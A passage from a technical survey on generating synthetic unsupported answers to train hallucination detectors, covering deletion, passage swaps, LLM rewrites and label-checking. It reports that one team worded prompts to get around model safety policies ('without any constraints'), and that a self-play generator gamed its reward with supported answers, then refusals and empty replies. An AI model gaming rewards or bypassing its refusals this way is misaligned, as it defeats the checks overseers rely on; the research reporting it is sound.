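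The test examples came from the same deletion program as the training negatives, so these gains mainly show that models can learn to notice this kind of gap. The gains were much smaller on the ordinary fact-checking tests, which contain no artificial deletions. The largest was 2.6 points, for ALBERT on HoVer, and six of the nine were below one point.

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, provide stronger evidence that deletion helps with real errors. They trained small detectors for text written by LLMs and avoided rules such as entity swaps, which they considered too closely tied to the mistakes of older summarizers. One of their two methods starts from about 300 news articles:

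1. Divide an article into three chunks and have GPT-4 summarize each in one sentence.
2. Split the summary into atomic facts, meaning single statements, and merge them in every combination to make shorter claims.
3. Delete each sentence of the chunk in turn.
4. Check automatically whether the shortened chunk still supports each atomic fact. A claim is supported if all its facts are, and unsupported if any one is not.

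The deletion follows a fixed rule, but a language model writes the claims. Supported and unsupported examples both use shortened chunks, with median lengths of 162 and 161 words, so context length reveals little about the label. The method also pairs each summary with the article's other two chunks, which is a form of passage replacement, and checks the labels in the same way.

Their other method has GPT-4 write the context as well. For each fact in a human-written claim, GPT-4 produces two sentences that support the fact only when combined. In the bridge example, these could be "The winner of the 1929 competition designed the Harlow Bridge" and "Ada Renn won the 1929 competition". GPT-4 turns the sentences into a document, then writes another document that leaves out one of the two sentences. Tang and colleagues discarded the 53% of documents with a missing sentence that still supported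 the claim.

In a check of 40 examples from each method, the labels matched the agreed answers for 78% of the deletion examples and 80% of the others. Individual human annotators matched them 88% and 85% of the time on average, respectively.

Even so, the data helped. The team trained the largest detector, which has 770 million parameters, on about 7,000 examples from each method and 21,000 from an existing dataset of human-written inference problems. It reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on ten human-labelled datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Nearly all of those datasets contain model-written text with no deliberately inserted errors. The table shows the results of leaving out parts of the training data.

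| Training data | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Inference problems only | 59.9% |
| With GPT-4's documents | 71.5% |
| With sentence deletions | 72.7% |
| With both | 74.7% |

Part of the improvement comes from better calibration. These scores use a fixed cut-off of 0.5 between supported and unsupported. Tuning the cut-off for each dataset raised the detector trained only on inference problems to 69.1% and the full detector to 75.1%, which reduced the gain from 14.8 points to 6.0. The deletion data also includes multi-fact claims and chunks from elsewhere in the article, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of deletion.

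Tang and colleagues also trained the same network on 7,000 examples in which GPT-4 inserted errors into summary sentences. On held-out examples built from paired sentences, this version scored below chance, while the version trained on deletions beat every existing detector they tried. This comparison favours deletion because the test examples also depend on a missing sentence.

### Replacing the whole passage

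A program can pair a question and its gold answer with a different passage, usually one that shares many words with the question. This takes little compute and imitates a search step that fetches the wrong document, but the new passage may be too obviously wrong.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) measured how easy such negatives are while building SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The model must either copy the answer from the paragraph or abstain. They paid crowd workers to write 53,775 questions that the paragraphs did not answer. Each question had to be about its paragraph's subject, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type.

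They compared these questions with two kinds generated automatically. One kind pairs an existing question with another paragraph from the same article, chosen by a word-overlap score that gives rare words more weight. The other keeps the paragraph but edits the question by rule, replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with antonyms. For each kind, they trained three models and tested them on a roughly equal mix of unanswerable questions of that kind and answerable questions, using the same answerable questions each time.

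| Unanswerable questions | Best model's F1 |
|---|---|
| Edited by rule | 89.6 |
| Paired with another paragraph | 83.0 |
| Written by people | 67.6 |

F1 here measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, and abstaining on an unanswerable question earns full marks. People scored an F1 of 89.0 on the human-written set.

Rajpurkar and colleagues say replacement paragraphs are easy to spot because they are often not very relevant to the question and may contain nothing of the type it asks for. Some may also paraphrase the correct answer, which makes the label wrong. The human-written questions had label errors too, since 7 of 100 sampled were answerable.

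The type of edit does not fully explain the difference, because 41% of the human-written questions in the same sample used an antonym or a swapped name, number or date, much like the rule-edited ones. Whether a plausible wrong answer is present probably matters more. When models answered a human-written unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible answer the crowd worker had marked.

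A builder can apply the same requirement to passages. The Tarrant passage meets it because it names a designer and gives a length, whereas a passage about the Harlow Bridge's repainting would not. Deleting the supporting sentence from the original context also meets it, because Paul Voss and 380 metres are still there. However, the experiment trained and tested each model on the same kind of question, so the scores measure how easy each kind is to learn, not how much it helps a detector find real errors.

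Atanasova and colleagues also found replaced evidence fairly easy to recognize. They replaced each claim's evidence with that of another claim with the most similar wording. Without special training, their models recognized the new evidence as insufficient in 70% to 98% of cases. Training on deletions usually raised these figures, for example from 82% to 95% for RoBERTa on FEVER, but on VitaminC it lowered ALBERT's from 81% to 76%.

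### Withholding the passage and letting a model answer

All these operations keep a correct answer, but that answer may not resemble what a model writes when its context is missing information. A semi-natural method changes only the context by rule and has a model write the answer. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) used this method to build the RAGognize dataset.

The prompts use Wikipedia facts whose references date from after 23 May 2024, so that the models writing the answers could not have learned them in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a question and a reference answer for each fact. A search then found passages similar to the one containing the fact. An unanswerable prompt contains only these similar passages, while an answerable prompt replaces one of them with the passage containing the fact. Four models from the Llama and Mistral families each responded to 2,315 answerable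 and 2,308 unanswerable prompts, giving 18,492 responses.

A model may decline to answer when the passage is missing, so withholding the passage does not guarantee a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each response with its context and marked the unsupported spans. One person checked 100 responses and found an F1 of 95.4% for the whole-answer labels. This was only a rough check, and it did not test the span boundaries.

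The number of negatives depends heavily on the model. Llama-2-7B, from 2023, hallucinated on 70.9% of the unanswerable prompts. Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025 that Ridder and colleagues tested separately, hallucinated on only 2.9%. At these rates, collecting 1,000 negatives would take about 1,400 unanswerable prompts with Llama-2-7B and about 35,000 with Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B hallucinated more often, on 8.3% of prompts, when the needed passage was present. Withholding evidence may therefore be a poor way to collect errors from newer models.

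The data may still be useful for training. Ridder and colleagues built a detector into Qwen3-4B, trained it on RAGognize and tested it on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Its AUROC for whole answers was 0.874, compared with 0.919 for LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth. On RAGognize, LettuceDetect scored 0.658. The two detectors differ in size and design, so the training data may explain only part of the difference.

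### When the answer is true but the context disagrees

Replacing a name in a passage about real people or places creates an unusual negative, because the gold answer is still true in the world but now contradicts the context. Models make the same kind of error when they correct a source they were supposed to follow.

*Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by replacing named entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts. In one version, GPT-4o chose a substitute of the same type and similar length. In the other, a program added random noise to the entity's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it in a language model) and took the word whose embedding was closest to the result. Models then summarized, rephrased or answered questions about the altered texts. An output counted as a harmful correction if it contained the original entity but not the substitute. For instance,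 a model might describe Confucius as Chinese when the source calls him a US philosopher.

In GPT-4o's summaries, this happened to 2.1% of the entities that GPT-4o had replaced and 5.4% of those that the noise method had replaced. These rates look low partly because summaries leave out most entities. Among entities that appeared in the summary in either form, the shares were about 10% and 32%. The noise method replaces even multi-word names with a single word, which may make the change easier to notice.

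Corrections were more common for important facts. With the noise method, the rate was 11.8% for entities in the first quarter of a text and 20.5% for those central to its theme. Larger models usually corrected more than smaller ones from the same family, although o4-mini, a small reasoning model, had the highest overall rate for summaries, 7.7%. Telling GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to use only the given text roughly halved their correction rates.

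The question-answering test is closer to a detector's task. GPT-4o was given a text that it had altered and had to choose between the original entity and the substitute. It picked the substitute, which was the one in the text, only 67.3% of the time. This result may overstate the problem, because GPT-4.1 wrote the questions from the unaltered text and some may have pointed to the original entity.

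These rates show that models make the kind of error a context-side name swap imitates, but they all come from deliberately falsified sources, so they do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. A detector that relied on world knowledge would mark these answers as correct.

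## Having a language model rewrite the answer

Unlike editing rules, a language model can add new details to the answer. This widens the range of errors but reduces control, because the model may also make unrequested changes.

### The usual steps

1. Give the model the question, the context and the gold answer.
2. Name one type of error and explain it, usually with worked examples.
3. Ask for an answer that sounds plausible but that the context does not support, and limit its length.
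4. Sample several candidates at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random.
5. Have a model compare or score the candidates, and keep the best one.

A prompt for the bridge example might read:

```
Context: [the three sentences about the bridges]
Question: Who designed the Harlow Bridge, and how long is it?
Correct answer: Ada Renn designed it, and it is 412 metres long.

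Rewrite the correct answer so that it gives a cause that the context
does not support. Make it sound plausible. Add at most ten words, and
keep the tone of the correct answer.
```

### Errors that word-level rules miss

In reply, a model might write "Ada Renn designed it, and it is 412 metres long because she wanted to outdo the Corran Bridge." (This rewrite and the next one are invented.) The designer and the length are still right, but the context gives no reason for the length. Swapping words in the gold answer could not produce this error, because the gold answer doesn't mention any reason for the length.

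A rewrite can also spread an error over several sentences: "Paul Voss first planned the Harlow Bridge as a copy of his 380-metre Corran Bridge. Ada Renn took over the design and extended it to 412 metres." This example merges facts about two bridges into an invented event. A detector that checks one sentence at a time, as FactCC did, would have no information about whose design Renn took over when it checked the second sentence.

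*HAD* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) uses GPT-4o to insert 11 types of error into correct outputs. Several are hard to produce by swapping words, including confused time periods or events, reversed cause and effect, and invented quotes from real people. Other types, such as output in the wrong format, are unrelated to whether a context supports the output.

A model may not write such errors unless prompted to. In some well-known datasets, the language model does little more than swap names.

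### HaluEval

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that many later projects follow in *HaluEval*. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) write 30,000 wrong texts, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and news summaries. The questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset built on Wikipedia.

Each prompt has three parts. The first is an instruction for ChatGPT to act as a "hallucination answer generator" and write something plausible but incorrect. The second describes the error patterns, and the third gives examples of them, such as changing "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70". The four patterns for question answering are contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, and giving an answer that does not follow from the passage. The wrong answer can be at most about five words longer than the right one.

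Li and colleagues sampled two candidate answers for each question, one by giving ChatGPT the whole instruction at once and the other by giving it the instruction piece by piece over a conversation.

ChatGPT then chose between the two candidates. Its instructions were to pick the "best and correct answer", and the demonstrations paired a right answer with a wrong one. In the real task, both candidates were supposed to be wrong, so looking for the correct answer should lead ChatGPT to pick the more convincing error. The candidate it picked went into the dataset.

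This filter selects for plausibility but does not check that the answer is wrong. If one candidate is correct, a good judge will choose it, and a supported answer will enter the dataset labeled as unsupported. Li and colleagues report no human check of the generated texts and acknowledge that the process still needs quality control.

This risk is greater because 5,102 of the 10,000 wrong answers to questions are of the "too general or too specific" kind. For example, "It is several hundred metres long" is too general an answer about the Harlow Bridge, but the context supports it. One of the demonstrations for summaries is also debatable. The wrong summary describes a chameleon as "abandoned and neglected by its owners". In the article, an animal charity calls it an abandoned and neglected pet, but an inspector says only that its owners may have released it. The summary overstates the conclusion,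 though some annotators would probably accept it.

For dialogue, all three patterns are entity swaps, and 8,330 of the 10,000 replies replace a name with a very similar one. In the demonstration, Steven Spielberg replaces Christopher Nolan. A program with a list of film directors could make the same swap.

ChatGPT was poor at recognizing these errors. It classified 62.59% of the question-answering examples correctly without retrieved facts and 76.83% with them. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to how closely the wrong texts resemble the right ones. But Chen and colleagues' detector scored almost perfectly, which suggests that a trained model can easily separate the two, perhaps by surface clues.

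The same approach was still in use in 2025. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) prompts the model to act as a "mature hallucination generator" that may use any method it has learned. A judge then picks the better of two answers. For *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a competition on marking hallucinated spans, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each question from retrieved text and then inserted an error into its own answer, producing about 48,000 samples. Because one model wrote both versions, the original and altered answers probably differ less in style than when a model rewrites a human answer.

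### The controlled pipeline

In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) tried to control both the type of error and the style of the text. They took 1,000 good replies from each of three dialogue datasets and ran the same pipeline with six LLMs from the Claude 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families.

A person first defines the error patterns, each with a description and one example. The experiments used three: an inconsistent entity, irrelevant content and a nonsensical reply. An LLM writes three candidates for each reply and pattern. The same LLM then acts as a judge and scores each candidate from 1 to 10, with higher scores for replies that are both more hallucinated and more plausible. Unlike the HaluEval judge, this one is told to look for an error. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the negative.

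Style alignment addresses shortcuts, which are features such as length or tone that let a detector tell good replies from hallucinated ones without checking them against the context. Claude 3 Sonnet describes the style of the good replies in batches, then repeatedly merges the descriptions into a short list. For one dataset of film recommendations, the list includes a casual tone, replies of one or a few sentences, positive language and occasional humour. The generator receives this list as writing guidelines, but the error pattern takes priority if the two conflict.

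Each LLM produced a dataset of 1,000 good replies and 3,000 negatives for each benchmark. Xie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-based detector on 70% of each dataset and tested it on 20%. The detectors' mean F1 across the three benchmarks and six generators was 0.938, compared with 0.613 for the six LLMs when prompted to act as detectors.

The test data were therefore also synthetic and came from the same generator as the training data. The mix of classes also inflates the scores. If the test sets keep three negatives for every good reply, a detector that flags everything scores 0.857. The trained detectors score only 0.081 higher than that, and the prompted LLMs score well below it.

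Two of the three patterns are also unlike most hallucinations in document-based answers. The example of a nonsensical reply only drops the words "not sure of the meaning" from the good reply, so it adds no unsupported claim. The entity pattern is closest to a normal hallucination, and it was the hardest to detect. On OpenDialKG, one of the three datasets, its F1 was 0.858, compared with 0.932 and 0.947 for the other two patterns. When Xie and colleagues left entity errors out of the training data, the score on them fell to 0.451.

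The evidence for style alignment is weaker than the evidence for error patterns. Alignment brought the negatives 7% to 12% closer to the good replies on three measures of distance between sets of texts. But on test data from the full pipeline, detectors trained without alignment averaged 0.930, just 0.008 lower than those trained with it, while detectors trained without error patterns averaged 0.856. On data from other generators, detectors trained without alignment did better than those trained with it, at 0.867 compared with 0.846.

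The results for transfer between dialogue datasets conflict. In the paper's summary table, the version with alignment scores higher, 0.867 to 0.824, but the detailed scores for the version without alignment average 0.889. Asking for a matching style is easy and sensible, but these experiments do not establish that it produces better detectors.

### Pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Newer pipelines often start from raw documents instead of gold answers, use different models for different steps, and check the labels with several models.

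Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, built the Hallucination Diagnosis Generator, which turns Wikipedia pages into training data in four stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writes tasks about a page, covering summarization, logical reasoning and mathematics, and Qwen3-32B answers them.
2. Qwen3-32B inserts errors into the answers. It replaces key entities in summaries ("red rose" becomes "pink rose") and alters one step in a chain of reasoning. Precise figures in summaries also become vague ones. Separately, a program adds distracting information to the context or deletes relevant details.
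3. Four models judge whether each label is correct, and the pipeline combines their verdicts by confidence. Two are general LLMs (Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1), and two are trained detectors (Lynx and MiniCheck-7B).
4. Qwen3-32B adds the sentence that contains the error, a difficulty level and an explanation.

The result was 18,453 samples, of which 5,999 contain a hallucination. Altering a reasoning step does more than swap words, because a wrong step can affect everything that follows. Replacing exact figures with vague ones is more questionable. In the paper's example, "3,900 people" becomes "nearly 4,000 people", which many readers would accept as supported.

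Liu and colleagues used the data to train Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. Its average F1 over seven test sets rose from 76.74 to 79.65. The best of the other specialized detectors, Lynx-8B, averaged 77.25. They also report in the abstract that their model surpasses earlier detectors on HaluEval, but in their results table it scores 83.96 there and Lynx-8B scores 86.96. On the RAGTruth portion, training raised the score from 61.28 to 68.52. They did not test the rewritten answers and the edited contexts separately, so it is unclear which of them helped.

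In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) had the same model write both supported and unsupported claims from similar prompts, without using gold answers. For their HalluClaim dataset, they cleaned a sample of web pages down to 86,024 documents. Llama-3.3-70B recast each document in one of 18 ways, for example as a letter, an interview or a meeting summary, and then wrote one claim about it. Half the claims are supported, a quarter contradict the document and a quarter are baseless.

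The prompt for contradicted claims requires an error that is "identifiable as incorrect upon a quick read", which probably improves the labels but makes the negatives easier. The next step also favours easy examples, because Bergeron and colleagues kept a claim only if Qwen3-32B agreed with its label. This filter removed just 3.5% of the data. The discarded claims may include good negatives that Qwen3-32B failed to detect as well as mislabelled ones.

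They then built pairs to train a detector to prefer Qwen3-32B's verdict and explanation to those of a much smaller model. They kept the 75,360 pairs in which two other LLMs also preferred Qwen3-32B's response. Training on these pairs raised Qwen3-4B's balanced accuracy from 73.8% to 75.7% on LLM-AggreFact, an 11-dataset version of the human-labelled benchmark from the MiniCheck paper. On the RAGTruth portion, it rose only from 83.7% to 84.0%. Because the training data also contain Qwen3-32B's reasoning, these gains may not come from the synthetic claims.

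### What rewriting costs

Each rewritten negative takes several model calls, while swapping a name takes almost no computing. Xie and colleagues generated three candidates for every negative they kept and had a judge score the candidates. Xu and colleagues sampled five candidates for each of 10,000 source texts per error type, or up to 550,000 candidates across 11 types, and kept about 90,000. Even then, when they reviewed 1,240 synthetic examples by hand to build a test set, only 66.37% met all their criteria without changes.

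Models may also refuse to write false statements. Xie and colleagues had to word the model's role carefully to get around safety policies, and they told the model in the prompt that it may write "without any constraints". They do not report how often models refused. In an earlier workshop version, they also noted that OpenAI restricted the use of ChatGPT's output to develop other companies' models.

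A model asked to insert an error often rewords the rest of the answer too. This makes span labels harder to produce, because comparing the rewrite with the gold answer also marks the harmless changes. Alternatively, the model can propose a small edit and a program can apply it.

Models also tend to write errors of the same type in similar ways. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of errors in answers based on the output of software tools. For one error type, a model added a sentence offering an action that no available tool could perform. In 99.0% of these examples, the answer ended with a question beginning "Would you like", so a detector could recognize the type from those three words. Two other error types were recognizable by length.

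Ivanov and colleagues replaced the phrase and added the same kinds of offer to supported examples, with tools that could carry them out. To remove the length clue for overlong answers, they also used the same answers as supported examples by adding the missing facts to the tool's output.

**A different generator.** A detector can learn patterns specific to the model that wrote its negatives. The table shows the F1 scores of Xie and colleagues' detectors, averaged over the three dialogue datasets.

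| LLM that wrote the training negatives | Test negatives from the same LLM | Test negatives from the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.985 | 0.708 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.958 | 0.844 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.940 | 0.854 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.938 | 0.844 |
| Mistral Large | 0.924 | 0.904 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.884 | 0.921 |

The detector that scores highest on data from its own generator scores lowest on data from the other generators. On OpenDialKG, its F1 fell from 0.977 to 0.651. The detector trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's negatives shows the reverse, partly because the other five models wrote easier test data. A near-perfect score on held-out data from the same generator may therefore mean that the negatives share an obvious clue.

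Mixing negatives from several LLMs while keeping the total number constant raised the average on unseen generators from 0.846 to 0.878, but lowered it on familiar ones from 0.938 to 0.912.

If the generator stays fixed, its errors can become too easy for the detector as the detector improves. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains the two against each other. The detector judges each generated answer ten times, and the generator's reward rises with the number of times the detector misses the error, but drops to zero if it misses every time. This steers the generator toward errors that are hard but still possible to catch.

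The generator learned to get the reward by writing supported answers, which the detector correctly did not flag. Yang and colleagues then gave a reward only if the answer lacked the gold answer or named something found in neither the question nor the documents. The generator began producing refusals and empty replies, so the team added a separate penalty for those. In a check of ten answers from each version, nine were real hallucinations with all the safeguards in place, and none were with the reward conditions removed.

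They also tested a generator that never changed. The detector, a 4-billion-parameter model, started with an average F1 of 82.5 on LLM-AggreFact. After one round of training, it reached 83.3 with the fixed generator and 83.8 with the evolving one. After a second round, it fell to 73.6 with the fixed generator but rose to 84.4 with the evolving one. This suggests that generating more negatives with the same model and prompt can eventually make a detector worse, but it is a single comparison with one small model, so the size of the fall may not be typical.

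## Checking that a negative is really unsupported

A programmatic negative, such as a name swap by Kryściński and colleagues, is correctly labeled unsupported only if the context supported the gold answer and the change removed that support. A program that compares strings can't guarantee either condition, even though it inserted the error itself.

### When a rule leaves the answer supported

The table shows six ways a rule can work as intended and still produce a false negative example, meaning an answer labelled unsupported even though the context supports it. Some rows assume a slightly longer version of the bridge context.

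| Failure | What the rule does | Why the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | Replaces "Ada Renn" with "A. M. Renn" | Both names belong to the same person |
| Converted unit | Replaces "412 metres" with "1,352 feet" | The two lengths are equal |
| Replacement also true | Replaces "Ada Renn" with "Tom Hale" | A later sentence names Hale as co-designer |
| Repeated fact | Deletes the sentence with the length and designer | A photo caption reads "Ada Renn's 412-metre Harlow Bridge" |
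| Unclear pronoun | Deletes "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932" | "It is 412 metres long and was designed by Ada Renn" remains, and many readers would still connect "it" to the bridge in the question |
| Wrong gold answer | Replaces "Paul Voss" with "Ada Renn" in a faulty gold answer | The swap corrects the error |

A similar case appears in *AMRFact* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which makes negatives by converting a summary sentence into a graph of its meaning, changing the graph and converting it back into text. In its example of an error that uses material from outside the article, two tennis players will "play at this year's All England Club". The article names Wimbledon, which the All England Club hosts, so a reader might find the sentence clumsy but supported.

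Cao and Wang give an example in which an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" becomes one found in Bettisfield, another place named in the article. Bettisfield is a village in the historic county of Flintshire. If the owl was found there, the altered summary is still correct and more precise than the original. In-source swaps are more likely to cause this problem than swaps with outside names, because the people and places in an article are often related.

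Changing a verb to create a negative can also leave the statement true. The 2021 paper *Multivalent Entailment Graphs for Question Answering* tested whether models could tell if one statement follows from another. In its error analysis, 9% to 32% of the models' apparent false positives, depending on the type of statement, were generated negatives that were actually true. For example, "profits decline" was labeled as not following from "profits fall".

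Any rule that edits the context can miss a repeated mention of a fact. The program behind *Faithfulness-QA* replaces every occurrence of the matched name, but a shorter form of the name can remain elsewhere in the passage. One printed example changes the answer to a question about the rufiyaa, a currency, from "Maldives" to "Sri Lanka", but the accompanying passage still gives the Maldives as the answer. Pairing that passage with the original answer would produce a supposed negative that the passage supports.

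People also mislabel answers with unclear pronouns. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) found the answer "She is the nominee in 2016" labelled inconsistent with a text in which Hillary Clinton is the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. Their experts changed the label to consistent.

A wrong gold answer does the most damage because it can make both labels in a minimal pair wrong. In the last row of the table, "Paul Voss designed it" is labeled supported and "Ada Renn designed it" is labeled unsupported, when the reverse is true.

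### When a rewrite leaves the answer supported

With a rewrite, the builder has an instruction and an output but no reliable record of what changed. Asked to name the wrong designer, a model might return any of these invented answers:

- "The designer was Ada Renn, and the bridge measures 412 metres." This is a paraphrase.
- "Ada Renn designed it, and it is over 400 metres long." The change is too vague to be wrong.
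- "Paul Voss designed it, and it is 421 metres long." If the span label covers only the name, the whole-answer label is right, but the detector learns that "421 metres" is supported.

Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) measured in *Falsesum* how often such failures happen with a small language model. They removed phrases from news summaries and trained the model to fill the gaps, either with material from the article or with new material. To stop it from restoring the original summary, they left the removed phrases off the list of material it could use. They then checked 200 outputs by hand. Only 86% of the summaries filled from the article and 81% of those filled with new material were actually inconsistent with the article. In the others, the model had often filled the gap with the original phrase or one close to it. It also copied from the article when it was supposed to add new material,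 so only 65% of the outputs in the second group had the requested type of error.

Larger models make similar mistakes. Xu and colleagues found problems in GPT-4o's rewrites, including ignored instructions, misunderstood error types and wrongly marked spans. GPT-4o passed 82.3% of the rewrites when it checked them against written criteria, but a smaller share got through the later hand review unchanged.

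Chen and colleagues argue that inserting errors gives only an "illusion of control on label quality". They point out that the supposedly correct answers may also contain errors, since a model may have hallucinated without being asked to.

### Checks in order of cost

A simple check looks up the old and new names in a table of aliases and converts measurements to a common unit before comparing them. The comparison needs a small tolerance for rounding, because 1,352 feet is 412.1 metres, which a text might give as 412. The check misses descriptions that can be matched to a name only from context, such as "the winner of the 1929 competition". Utama and colleagues used an even simpler method, which compares only the main word of each phrase. It treats "The Queen" and "The Queen of England" as duplicates, but it would do the same with "the old bridge" and "the new bridge".

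The next check searches the whole context for any remaining mention of the old value if the context was edited, or for the new value if the answer was edited. Every in-source swap uses a value from the context, so finding the new value is a problem only if the context connects it to the subject of the question. A program can set aside negatives whose new value shares a sentence with that subject. In the original bridge context, "Paul Voss" shares a sentence only with the Corran Bridge, so that swap passes.

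String searches miss rewordings such as "just over four hundred metres", and a perfect score on them can be misleading. *Faithfulness-QA* reports an audit of 200 examples in which every passage contained the new name and none contained the old one, but it calls these checks "necessary but not sufficient". All 200 examples came from the half of the dataset built on SQuAD, while the Maldives example came from the other half.

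An entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, can catch some negatives that only reword the original. Qiu and colleagues used one to compare each corrupted summary with the original summary, and discarded the corrupted version if its entailment score exceeded 0.9. Comparing two short texts is easier than comparing an answer with a long document, but it cannot catch a replacement that the context also supports. For example, "Tom Hale designed it" does not follow from "Ada Renn designed it", even if the context names both as designers. The builder has to run the model on the context too.

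Qiu and colleagues added a second test, which removed summaries that differed too much from the article as measured by BARTScore. This score is based on the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the article. They trained the same detector on three datasets, with and without the two tests. The scores below are balanced accuracy, averaged over two sets of human-labelled summaries.

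| Training data | Examples before | Examples after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 1,003,355 | 81,270 | 57.4% | 65.8% |
| Falsesum | 287,884 | 25,258 | 52.6% | 56.0% |
| AMRFact | 283,140 | 13,834 | 61.1% | 68.2% |

The gains are large for so much less data, but they do not show how much harm the wrong labels did. Filtering removed more than 90% of FactCC's examples, and it is unlikely that most of them were wrongly labelled negatives. The second test probably also removed many valid but easy negatives. Qiu and colleagues chose both cut-offs to maximize accuracy on the benchmark's validation data, which favours the filtered versions.

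An LLM judge can read the context and the answer together and combine facts from several sentences. It should see the exact passage used to make the negative. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that access to the exact source helped stronger judges filter out unfaithful text. It also found that hallucination filters and filters based on a general quality score rejected largely different examples, so a high quality score does not confirm a label. This matters for pipelines such as the one in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, where several models score each altered text on fluency, coherence and naturalness as well as on whether the alteration is valid.

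Judges are especially likely to miss answers that are true but unsupported. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four large models from 2024 to list the unsupported claims in summaries. The best reached an F1 of 0.67. For all four, the most common kind of missed error was a correct fact that the source did not contain. When annotators replaced such facts with similar but false ones, 88.1% of the resulting errors were detected. A judge may therefore reject a valid negative made by deleting a well-known fact from the context, because it still recognizes the answer as true.

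The judges also flagged claims that followed from the source by a simple deduction, and they flagged summaries for leaving details out. Mistakes like these let supported text through as negative examples. For example, the bridge context supports "The Harlow Bridge is 32 metres longer than the Corran Bridge", but a judge that fails to do the subtraction would confirm an "unsupported" label.

Combining several LLM judges helps find labeling errors. Nahum and colleagues averaged the predictions of four LLMs, each with four prompts, and looked for examples where the average differed strongly from the existing label. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, experts agreed with the models rather than the existing label in more than two thirds of cases.

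Builders can also test a judge by planting errors and counting how many it finds. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports such a test of an LLM that marks and labels spans. The label was right in all 729 cases where a marked span coincided with a planted error. That figure leaves out planted errors the model never marked, and it does not measure how often the model flags correct content, a risk the paper acknowledges.

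The most expensive check is to have people read a sample of the negatives, and its value depends on who reads them. In Nahum and colleagues' study, two experts reviewed examples where the LLMs disagreed with the original labels. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.49 before discussion and 0.85 afterwards. Crowd workers with minimal qualifications had a kappa of about zero on disputed examples, which is no better than chance.

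Sample size also affects how precisely reviewers can estimate the error rate. If they find 16 wrong labels among 200 negatives, the estimated rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 13%. If they find none among 100, the number inspected per subset in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, the true rate could still be about 3%. A sample drawn from all the negatives may also include only a few from each rule, so a builder should sample each rule's negatives separately.

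### Why filtering removes hard negatives

Builders often keep a negative only if an existing detector or judge also labels it unsupported. As with the deleted evidence in fact checking, this also discards the valid negatives that existing models miss, which are the ones a new detector could learn the most from.

Suppose 800 of 10,000 negatives are actually supported, and the filter correctly classifies 90% of these and 85% of the other 9,200. It keeps 7,820 valid negatives and 80 mislabeled ones, which lowers the error rate from 8% to about 1%. It also discards 720 mislabeled negatives and 1,380 valid ones, so about two thirds of the discarded examples had correct labels.

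Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in their own pipeline in *FaithLens*. They discarded each training example when DeepSeek-V3.2-Think disagreed with its label, and warned that this can retain too many easy examples. To keep the data varied, they grouped similar examples and used the central one in each group as a probe. They then kept a training example only if showing it to the model made the correct labels more probable for at least half of the probes. This may improve the mix of the remaining examples, but it cannot restore the hard ones already discarded.

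A safer approach is to send rejected negatives to a different check or to a person. Unlike a detector in use, this reviewer can see the edit, which makes the question easier: "The original answer named Ada Renn. Does the context also name Paul Voss as the designer of the Harlow Bridge?"

Relabelling the rejected examples as supported is riskier, because in the calculation above it would mislabel 1,380 unsupported answers. It can still work when the judges are very confident. Nahum and colleagues took the examples whose labels their LLMs most strongly disputed, and either changed the labels or removed the examples. Both methods improved a trained detector's AUROC, and changing the labels worked better at high confidence. Doing the same to randomly chosen examples did not help.

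### Why concentrated errors do more harm

If a dataset has 10,000 supported examples and 10,000 negatives, but 8% of the negatives are in fact supported, a perfect detector flags the 9,200 valid negatives and passes the other 800. Measured against these labels, it has a recall of 92% and an accuracy of 96%, although it has made no mistakes.

If the 800 errors are scattered at random, training on them may do little harm. The context supports 10,800 answers in the dataset, and 7.4% of them are mislabeled. For any kind of supported answer, "supported" is still by far the more common label, and so the best prediction.

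Now suppose that 600 of the 800 errors are alias swaps, and that only 400 of the gold answers refer to someone by an alias. The context supports all 1,000 of these answers, but 60% are labeled "unsupported". A detector that fits the data will learn to flag aliases, and in use it will flag correct answers that refer to Ada Renn as "A. M. Renn".

A test set made in the same way would hide the problem. A detector that is perfect except that it flags every alias would match the labels of 9,800 negatives and 9,600 supported examples. Its accuracy would be 97%, higher than the perfect detector's.

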